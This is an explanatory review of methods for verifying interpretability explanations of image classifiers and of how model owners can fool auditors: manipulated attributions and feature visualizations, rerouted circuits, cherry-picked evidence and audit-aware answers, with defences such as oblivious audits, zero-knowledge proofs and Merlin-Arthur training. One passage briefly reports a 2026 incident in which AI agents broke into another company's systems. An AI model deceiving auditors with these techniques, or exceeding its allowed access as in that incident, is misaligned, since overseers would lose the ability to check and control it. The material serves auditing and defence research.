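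This last condition is extremely restrictive, because the activations in one layer determine those in the next. If a single image has to produce the first layer's activations from image A and a second-layer neuron's activation from image B, that neuron must have the same activation on A and B. This applies to every pair of images, so each second-layer neuron would have to be constant throughout the region, at least when every neuron counts as a component. That rarely happens in trained networks, so the theorem doesn't establish that the circuits in the experiments are subset-minimal. The proofs that those circuits match the model are unaffected, because the verifier checked each match directly.

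Monotonicity also leads to a way of finding the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components of which every passing circuit must include at least one. Suppose a circuit for the watch detector with two identical dial components passes if it labels a watch on a table correctly under zero ablation. Either dial alone gives a margin of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the circuit passes. A circuit with neither dial fails, so the two dials form a blocking set.

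Every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If the test is monotonic, any circuit that meets this condition passes, so the smallest passing circuit is the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set. In this example, either dial alone is enough.

In practice, the search looks only for small blocking sets. The collection it finds gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and if that collection itself passes the test, it is the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network with sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than the bound, and some matched it, which suggests that the test was close to monotonic in those cases.

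In a network of 34 neurons, testing every set of up to three neurons takes at most 6,579 checks. ResNet-101's 3,840 channels would form about 9.4 billion sets of three, and each set would need a separate call to the verifier.

### Pixels that provably fix the label

Verifiers can also prove that a set of pixels is sufficient, meaning that the label can't change while those pixels stay fixed, even if every other pixel changes by up to ε. Researchers usually find such a set by deletion. They start with every pixel fixed and go through them in order, using the verifier to check whether the label must stay the same when the current pixel and all those already freed vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it must, they free the current pixel too. Otherwise, the pixel stays fixed as part of the explanation.

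De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that this approach doesn't distinguish pixels included because the verifier found a counterexample from those left undecided only because time ran out. Their method, FAVEX, reports the two groups separately and lets the undecided pixels vary in later checks.

They illustrate the difference with a small network trained on breast-cancer data, where each case has nine measurements. Each measurement may vary by up to 0.6.

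| Measurement | Usual method | FAVEX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Proved invariant | Proved invariant |
| 6 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 7 | Time ran out, stays fixed | Unknown, may vary |
| 8 | Proved invariant | Counterexample |
| 9 | Time ran out, stays fixed | Counterexample |

Measurement 8 changes category because measurement 7 can now vary at the same time. The counterexample doesn't prove that measurement 8 is necessary, because the verifier has not ruled out that measurements 1 to 5 and 7 could change the label while measurement 8 stays fixed. De Palma and colleagues nevertheless consider features with counterexamples clearly decisive.

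Letting undecided pixels vary also makes counterexamples easier to find. On a network with 17 million parameters, the usual method took about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image, and found no counterexamples. FAVEX took 74 minutes per MNIST image and 109 per CIFAR-10 image, and found counterexamples for an average of 207 and 467 pixels, respectively. These averages come from only three images per dataset.

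FAVEX also saves time by testing groups of pixels together first, reusing earlier branches, and starting each search for a counterexample from the input that has come closest to being one. On a very small network, these changes reduced the average time for a traffic sign from 518 seconds to 26. But De Palma and colleagues say FAVEX still takes around an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters, even when those networks were trained to be easy to verify, and an auditor is more likely to face a network that wasn't.

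The explanations are not very sparse either. The MNIST explanations for the larger network averaged 457 of 784 pixels, or 58% of the image. Their size depends on the order in which pixels are deleted. With traffic signs and the very small network, explanations averaged 737 pixels under one order and 352 under another, although both sets were provably sufficient.

A proof of this kind covers only images in which the pixels outside the explanation change slightly, so it does not show that the classifier would keep the label if those pixels were blank. If the explanation for a watch photo contains only pixels from the dial, the wrist is still visible in every image the proof covers, and the classifier might still depend on it.

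### Making the network smaller

Shrinking the network before verifying it is another way to save time. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave similarly in the region and calculate how much error this could introduce. The smaller network gives a range for each logit that is guaranteed to contain the original network's value, so any set of pixels that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

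Overlapping ranges don't prove that the label can change, because the ranges may be too wide. In a simplified example with three inputs, fixing two of them gives the winning class a score of 31 to 59 and the other class 12 to 28, which proves that the label can't change. Fixing only one input gives ranges of 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap. Splitting one of the merged neurons again narrows these ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, so fixing that one input is enough.

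This approach reduced computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets. For traffic signs, each image still took an average of 10,235 seconds, or almost three hours.

Bassan and colleagues also tested two popular methods that look for sufficient pixels by sampling. At most 25% of their explanations were sufficient throughout the region, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% for one method and 0% for the other. One of the methods, Anchors, took about a second per image, so an engineer could reasonably use it to find candidate explanations to test.

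A user may also care about one mistake much more than others. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a classifier mistaking a stop sign for a 60 speed limit sign. Their method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that confusion. It then looks for the largest group from the top of the ranking that can vary without the score for "60" overtaking the score for "stop".

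Here the highlighted pixels vary and all the others stay fixed. The guarantee covers only the chosen pair of classes, so the sign could still receive a third label, and changing one more pixel might cause the dangerous mistake. But a proof about a specific fault is closer to what an auditor needs than a proof that a circuit and a model have similar logits.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

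A compact proof uses an explanation to prove something about the model, whereas the proofs described so far use the model to check an explanation. If the explanation is right, the compact proof should be shorter than one that checks every input.

Suppose somebody wants to prove that the watch detector labels every photo with a dial activation of 1 as "watch". If the strap and wrist activations can only be 0 or 1, checking every case takes four calculations. One calculation is enough, though, because both have positive weights, so the margin is lowest when both are 0. That margin is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is positive, so the claim holds. With 50 more components of positive weight, there would be 2^52 cases, but the proof would still need only the lowest margin.

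The same approach exposes the fault. To test the claim that no photo without a dial gets the label "watch", we compute the highest possible margin without a dial, which occurs when strap and wrist are both 1. This margin is 0.4, so the claim is false, and the counterexample is a bracelet on a wrist. Finding it required someone to state the claim, but not to choose a photo of a bracelet first.

Jason Gross and colleagues tested the approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and wrote 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs generally required a better understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the model gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was the small errors that an explanation does not account for. These may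 largely cancel in a real run, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up.

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025) used compact proofs to judge competing explanations of networks trained on an algebra problem. This is a demanding test, because an explanation that merely sounds plausible doesn't shorten the proof. A new explanation led to proofs that ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee.

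Both tasks have a limited list of possible inputs and a rule that gives the right answer for each. Image classification has neither, since nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a watch. A compact proof for an image classifier would therefore need a narrower claim, such as one about the effect of changing a particular set of pixels.

### Images and meanings that a proof cannot reach

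The difference between a watch and a bracelet is far too large for the regions in these experiments. Replacing a dark dial with bare skin might change each pixel of the dial by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than 30 times the CIFAR-10 radius. Widening the radius to 0.5 wouldn't work, because a plain grey image would then lie in the region around every photo. No classifier could keep the right label throughout the regions around both a photo of a watch and a photo of a bus.

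An engineer who suspects a particular cue could define the region differently, for example as every blend between a photo of a bracelet on a wrist and the same photo with the wrist painted over. Only the proportion of each photo varies within this region, so a verifier would have far fewer possibilities to cover. But the proof would apply only to the suspected cue in that one photo, and running the classifier on just the two photos might already reveal the fault.

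Verifying that a component detects dials is even harder, because the verifier needs the property in mathematical form. It can prove that a component's activation stays above 0.9 throughout a region, but a person has to decide whether the images in that region show dials. Another network could make that decision, but the proof would then show only that the component agrees with that network, which might itself respond to wall clocks.

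## Explanations as audit evidence when the model's owner may mislead

The inspectors described so far were honest and had the network's weights. In an audit, the classifier's owner often holds the weights, computes the explanation and has a stake in the result. The owner can hide a fault in several ways, and an auditor's ability to counter them depends largely on how much of the model the auditor can see.

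### Harmless explanations for the same labels

Suppose the watch detector has another component, with a weight of 0, that responds to warm colours. In every colour photo its activation equals that of the wrist component, because skin is warm in colour. The owner moves the wrist's weight of 1.5 to this component. The margin stays the same for every colour photo, so the detector still labels a bracelet on an arm "watch", but any gradient-based score for the wrist is now 0. That score is correct for the altered formula, but it misleads the auditor because "warm colours" sounds like a harmless detail of the photography.

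Neural networks leave far more room for this. Real photos make up a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and a network can behave almost arbitrarily on the rest without losing accuracy. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes three early demonstrations. Heo and colleagues (2019), Anders and colleagues (2020) and Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers with an extra penalty for any difference between the model's attribution scores and the scores the researchers wanted people to see.

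The attribution methods LIME and SHAP query the model on altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack from 2020 that exploits this weakness. A detector recognises the altered copies and passes them to a harmless model, while a biased model decides the real cases, so LIME and SHAP explain the harmless model.

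*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated this attack to test a possible defence, a quality score for explanations called AXE. The score was always higher for correct explanations than for manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one known attack, and an owner who knew about AXE could try to train a model to defeat it.

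### False feature pictures

An owner can also manipulate the feature pictures that people use to name a channel. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues did this by adding parts to the network that controlled what a synthesised picture showed. An auditor who examines the network's architecture can easily spot these additions.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, left the architecture alone and only retrained the weights. The search for a synthesised picture starts from random noise and moves in the direction that raises the channel's activation. Bareeva and colleagues retrain the network so that, on the route from the noise to a picture of their choice,

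activation = C − (γ/2) × |target − q|²

Here q is the current picture, and C and γ are constants. The activation now forms a smooth hill with its peak at the target, so each step moves the picture a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 10%, 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. Real photos lie away from this route, and a second training term keeps their activations close to the old values.

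In ResNet-50, the channel for wolf spiders was retrained so that its feature pictures would resemble a photo of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The new pictures showed a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the ball, but not the photo's composition. The network's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the channel still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly.

Their second example is closer to an audit. They trained a weapon detector on CLIP's features with every assault rifle mislabelled as harmless, then manipulated the picture synthesised for the internal feature that responds to rifles, so that an auditor would see a penguin. The detector still labelled all assault rifles "non-weapon", and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%.

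The attack leaves the labels unchanged, so the fault is still visible in them. Testing this detector on rifle photos would reveal the fault immediately, but an auditor might rely on feature pictures precisely because nobody has thought to test rifles.

Bareeva and colleagues suggest looking at the real photos that activate a feature most. About 91 of the rifle feature's top hundred photos were still in its top hundred after the attack (a Jaccard similarity of 0.84), and none of the new ones showed a penguin. This check needs a varied set of photos from someone other than the owner, because it would reveal nothing if the set had no rifles.

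It can also fail against other attacks. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* introduced ProxPulse, which changes both the synthesised pictures and the top real photos while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, ProxPulse gave most channels in a layer nearly the same picture, which would make an auditor suspicious. In one layer of AlexNet, it also reversed much of the order in which channels ranked the photos. Those channels had probably changed what they detect, so their new pictures may have been partly correct.

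### Rearranged circuits

Circuits held up better against ProxPulse. In the circuit extracted for one manipulated channel, at least half of the top channels in each earlier layer were the same as before the manipulation. Keeping only 30% of the circuit's weights removed the false pattern from the feature picture.

A second attack, CircuitBreaker, targets the extraction method itself, which was the gradient-based scoring of Hamblin and colleagues. It retrains the network to push the connections that used to score highest down the ranking, while keeping the network's predictions and the feature picture of the channel under study.

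The attack worked on channels in three layers of AlexNet. The network's overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the new ranking of connections had little in common with the old one. Both the old and new circuits looked plausible to the researchers. The new circuits also reproduced their channels' activations about as well as the old ones had, so the usual test of a circuit would not have detected the attack.

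This result may mean that retraining moved the computation to other connections, in which case the new circuit describes the new network correctly. Alternatively, the network may still rely on the old connections while the scores no longer show it. Removing the old connections from the retrained network would help to distinguish these cases. An auditor could also extract the circuit by patching, which doesn't use the scores that the attack targets. Manipulating several circuits at once without losing accuracy proved harder, so it makes sense for an auditor to ask for many circuits and to choose the classes without telling the owner in advance.

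A certificate of stability would not help here. It covers changes to the concept dataset, whereas these attacks change the weights.

### Choosing favourable evidence

An owner may be able to mislead an auditor without altering the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) considers explanations of the form "the answer would have been different if this had changed". A single decision often has several correct explanations of this form, so the owner can show the least embarrassing one. The paper also notes that nobody can rule out misleading explanations completely. The owner has a similar choice with circuits, because changing the photos, settings or random seed can produce a different circuit.

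The choice of photos can determine what a certified circuit contains. In the earlier example, the method abstained on the wrist component when only 30 of the 50 watch photos showed a wrist. An owner who wants the wrist component left out can submit such a set and still get a valid certificate.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies an owner who selects the test cases for a fairness audit. Its three image classifiers label faces as attractive or not, and they give the positive label to one group about 35% as often as to the other. The simulated owner looks for a sample that makes the classifier appear fair but stays statistically close to the original photos. The owner can measure closeness in pixels or in a network's internal activations, depending on which test the auditor is likely to run. Auditors can avoid this problem by collecting their own photos.

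### Checking explanations from the outside

Customers and journalists rarely see the model's weights, but they could pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many cases this would take.

In this setting, an explanation of one decision consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should give the model's labels inside it. For a photo of a watch, the region might contain all similar photos and the rule might be "always 'watch'". The auditor receives n random inputs with the model's labels and explanations. An explanation is bad if its rule's label differs from the model's for more than a fraction γ of the real cases in its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations.

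To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases that fall inside its region. Let λ be the share of all real cases that fall inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, an auditor can succeed with

n = 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

ε₂ is the allowed error in the estimated share, and ε₁ is the allowed relative error in the threshold γ. With all three tolerances at 0.1, the formula gives about a million cases if every region contains at least 1% of real cases, and about ten billion if the smallest region contains one case in a million.

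They also prove that no auditing method can do much better in general. Unless n is nearly proportional to 1/λ, every method fails at least a third of the time on some classifier and set of explanations. This holds even when each rule predicts a single label throughout a box-shaped region.

The problem is severe for images because an accurate simple rule tends to hold only in a very small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with artificial data on three nested spheres, where points on the middle sphere belong to one class and all others belong to a second. For points on the outer sphere, any linear rule that is wrong less than a sixth of the time covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. That is about one case in 20,000 with 10 dimensions and less than one in 10^47 with 100.

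The formula for spheres doesn't apply directly to photos, because real photos have many thousands of colour values but vary in far fewer independent ways. The paper argues from examples instead of measuring λ for photos, but the examples are convincing. An attribution map of a particular dog follows that dog's outline, and nobody would expect the same pixel weights to classify another photo. Anchors tests its sufficient pixels by pasting them onto other images, and a random collection of photos would contain practically none of the resulting pictures.

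The result applies to auditors who receive random cases. An auditor allowed to submit altered photos could deliberately fill a region with them, if the owner answers honestly. Passing the check would still establish little, because a rule can match the labels in its region and mislead people about the reason for them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a trustworthy audit of such explanations requires a third party with more access to the model.

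### Answers prepared for the auditor

Owners can also change their answers when they know an auditor is asking. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from advertising. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent adverts, ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

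A fairness audit needs very few false answers to go wrong. Suppose the auditor compares how often two groups of 200 people get a positive decision, and the owner has to reduce the gap by one percentage point to pass. Changing two of the 400 answers is enough. The auditor can include control questions to which the model's true answers are already known. If k of the n questions are controls and the owner changes m answers, the chance of catching at least one change is

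1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where q is the probability that the owner does not recognise a control question. With two changes and 20 controls that the owner can't recognise, the chance is only 9.5%.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the owner which cases the auditor will check. The owner labels many more cases than the auditor will check and sends the auditor a digest that commits the owner to those labels. The auditor then retrieves a few of the labels through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique in which the owner's computer processes an encrypted request without the owner finding out which labels it returns. The auditor can also check that the retrieved labels match the digest.

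The owner now has to falsify enough answers to pass on a sample that nobody outside the audit can predict. With two groups of 200 and positive decisions for about half of each, the gap in a random sample typically differs from the gap in the whole set by about five percentage points. Removing just one point from the gap might not be enough to pass, so the owner has to falsify more answers to be safe, which raises the risk of detection.

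The protocol requires no change to the model and little computation. It protects the auditor's measurements, but the auditor still has to decide what to measure. An auditor who suspects the wrist cue would have to put bracelets into the large set, along with enough other objects to hide the suspicion.

### Proving which model an explanation comes from

An owner who keeps the weights secret could explain one model and deploy another. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Their system works with LIME, in these steps:

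1. The owner publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. The string doesn't reveal the weights, and the owner cannot later find different weights that match it. The owner also commits to a secret random number.
2. A customer submits a case together with another random number. The two numbers jointly determine which points near the case LIME will use, so the owner can't pick convenient ones.
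3. The owner runs the committed model on the case and on these points, then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, usually giving closer points more weight. The largest coefficients are the explanation.
4. The owner produces a proof that the points, the model's outputs and the fit are all correct.
5. The customer checks the proof, without needing the weights.

Proving every step of the fitting procedure would be slow, so the proof covers only the quality of the result. The owner supplies a second set of numbers from which anyone can calculate a lower limit on the error of the best possible fit. If the explanation's error is 3.02 and the limit is 3.00, the explanation's error is at most 0.02 above that of the best possible fit.

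Producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, and checking it at most 0.12 seconds. These networks had two layers of 16 neurons and 14 to 23 inputs, such as a person's age or income. An image classifier like ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and each explanation requires proofs for hundreds of runs, so the method is far from practical for images.

LIME can also give an empty explanation when every nearby point gets the same label. Yadav and colleagues therefore built a version that first searches for the closest point with a different label and explains the model there. This raised the time per proof to almost five minutes.

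The proof shows that the explanation came from the committed model by the agreed method. Yadav and colleagues say it can't stop an owner from training the model to make biased decisions and give innocent explanations. In the watch detector, the owner could move the wrist's weight to "warm colours" before committing to the weights, and every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues suggest that preventing this would take a zero-knowledge proof of the training. The explanation would also have to be faithful and stable, which no proof of correct calculation can ensure.

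### Training a classifier against a misleading prover

Wäldchen and colleagues build the audit into the classifier by using three networks. Merlin receives the whole image and selects a few features, such as a small set of pixels. Arthur receives only these features and outputs a class or "don't know". Morgana also selects features, but does so to make Arthur output the wrong class, and Arthur has no way to distinguish which of the two made the selection.

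Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a secret code. Suppose that sea and sky appear equally often in photos of boats and islands. Merlin could show Arthur the sea whenever the photo contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature is evidence of the class. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur the sea in a photo of an island, which he would then classify as a boat.

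The guarantee depends on two error rates that anyone can measure on test images. Let e_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, and e_s the rate at which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each for the worse of two classes. Precision is the probability that another image containing the same feature belongs to the same class. If both classes are equally common, then

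precision ≥ 1 − e_c − r × e_s / (1 − e_c + r × e_s), with r = κ/α

The number α compares Morgana's skill at finding such features with Merlin's. The number κ describes a property of the data that can be illustrated with a small example. One class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, plus one picture with six different fish. The other class has six pictures with a different one of these fish in each, plus one picture with all six fruits. Each fruit appears once in each class, so Arthur learns nothing about the class from seeing one. Yet the rule "fruit means the first class, fish means the second" works for six of the seven pictures in each class, and Morgana can exploit it only in the seventh. Here κ is 6.

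With e_c at 5% and e_s at 1%, the guaranteed precision is 94% if r is 1, 78% if r is 20 and 44% if r is 100. Nobody can currently measure κ for a realistic collection of images, so the two error rates alone don't establish how informative the features are.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested the system against a dishonest owner. They used census data to train a classifier that accepts only men, allowed Merlin to show one feature per person, and penalised him for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed the education of men and the working hours of women, and Arthur learned to infer sex from the choice of feature. When Arthur was also trained to resist Morgana, Merlin revealed sex despite a moderate penalty. With a larger penalty he hid it, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

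They had removed marital status and family relationship from the data for this test because both are closely linked to sex, and Merlin could have used them to communicate a person's sex. The game therefore prevents arbitrary codes, but it doesn't prevent Merlin from using a feature that is correlated with the hidden one, as warm colours are with wrists in the altered watch detector.

The original method works poorly on large images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) has Merlin and Morgana choose named concepts instead of pixels. For photos, a version of CLIP scores how well each concept in a fixed vocabulary matches the image, and Arthur sees the scores of 32 concepts. In the table, "right" is how often Arthur names the correct class with Merlin's help, and "not misled" is how often he avoids a wrong class when Morgana chooses.

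| Dataset | ResNet-50, right | Pixels: right / not misled | Concepts: right / not misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photos) | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic (classes defined by logical rules) | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |

A classifier that always answered "don't know" would score 100% for resisting Morgana, so the high scores are not impressive by themselves. The pixel version on CIFAR-100 comes close to always answering this way. The concept version is much better because it also gives the right class, although some of its lead over ResNet-50 probably comes from CLIP's much larger training set.

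Turan and colleagues also planted spurious cues in computer-drawn scenes. When every training image of the affected class contained the cue, accuracy in the three-class version fell by 5.2 percentage points on images without it, compared with 3.7 points for a similar classifier trained without Merlin and Morgana. When 1% of the training images lacked the cue, accuracy fell by 2.3 points, compared with 4.3 points for the classifier trained without Merlin and Morgana. Training against Morgana seems to help a classifier learn from a few counterexamples, but it can't make up for having none.

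An auditor could train a separate Morgana and measure how often it fools the owner's classifier. This test is reliable only if the auditor's Morgana is about as capable as the owner's Merlin. The approach also works only for classifiers built this way, so it can't explain an existing ResNet. The concepts match their names only if CLIP applies the names correctly.

### How much access an auditor needs

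Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much additional access helps an auditor. In one experiment, the owner of a small classifier sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the label is wrong but the logit has a similar size. The auditor trains a second network to distinguish these false answers from honest ones. The network's AUC measures how well it does this, and guessing gives 0.50.

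With only the labels, the score stayed at about 0.50 no matter how many questions the auditor asked. On average across the other settings, adding the logit raised the score by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains the most information about the input, which makes a mismatch with the question easier to see.

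More questions helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger detector hardly helped. The pattern reversed when the task was to measure unfairness in honest answers. More questions and computing power then helped most, and access to the hidden layers made little difference.

These classifiers had five inputs and used artificial data. The dishonest owner returned real activations from the wrong input, but a more determined owner might invent activations that fit the question. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a label, but an auditor would need a better detector to notice it.

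Detectors trained on known tricks may also miss new ones. In another of their experiments, detectors with full access to language models scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

An auditor who has the weights can extract circuits from photos of their own choice, compare several methods and run the model on altered images. This rules out selective reporting by the owner and, if the auditor can confirm that the same weights are in use, a swapped model. The owner could still have trained the model to look innocent, so the auditor also has to check labels on images where a fault would show.

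Companies seldom grant that much access. Goyal and colleagues cite the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

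### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act treats explanations of high-risk systems mainly as information for the organisations that use them. Article 13 requires enough transparency to "enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". For a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system".

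Explanations can also serve as supporting documentation under the Act. Annex IV requires the technical file to include, among other things, test results and a description of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". When an outside body has to assess a system, Annex VII allows it access to the trained model only if other reasonable means "have proven to be insufficient", so it must first rely on the owner's documents and tests. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

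The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats explanations mainly as information for users. Its 2024 principles on transparency, written with the Canadian and British regulators, list what a maker should communicate about a device, including its intended use, its performance and, "when available, logic". The evidence that a device is safe and effective has to come from performance testing. US law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a good explanation can't exempt an image classifier from the FDA's review.

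The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives explanations a larger part in the safety case. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. Pilots and controllers receive this information as users. For developers, certifiers and accident investigators, explainability is part of AI assurance, alongside requirements for data, training and testing. Explanations used for assurance are supporting evidence, and the applicant still has to show by other means that the system performs safely under the conditions it was designed for.
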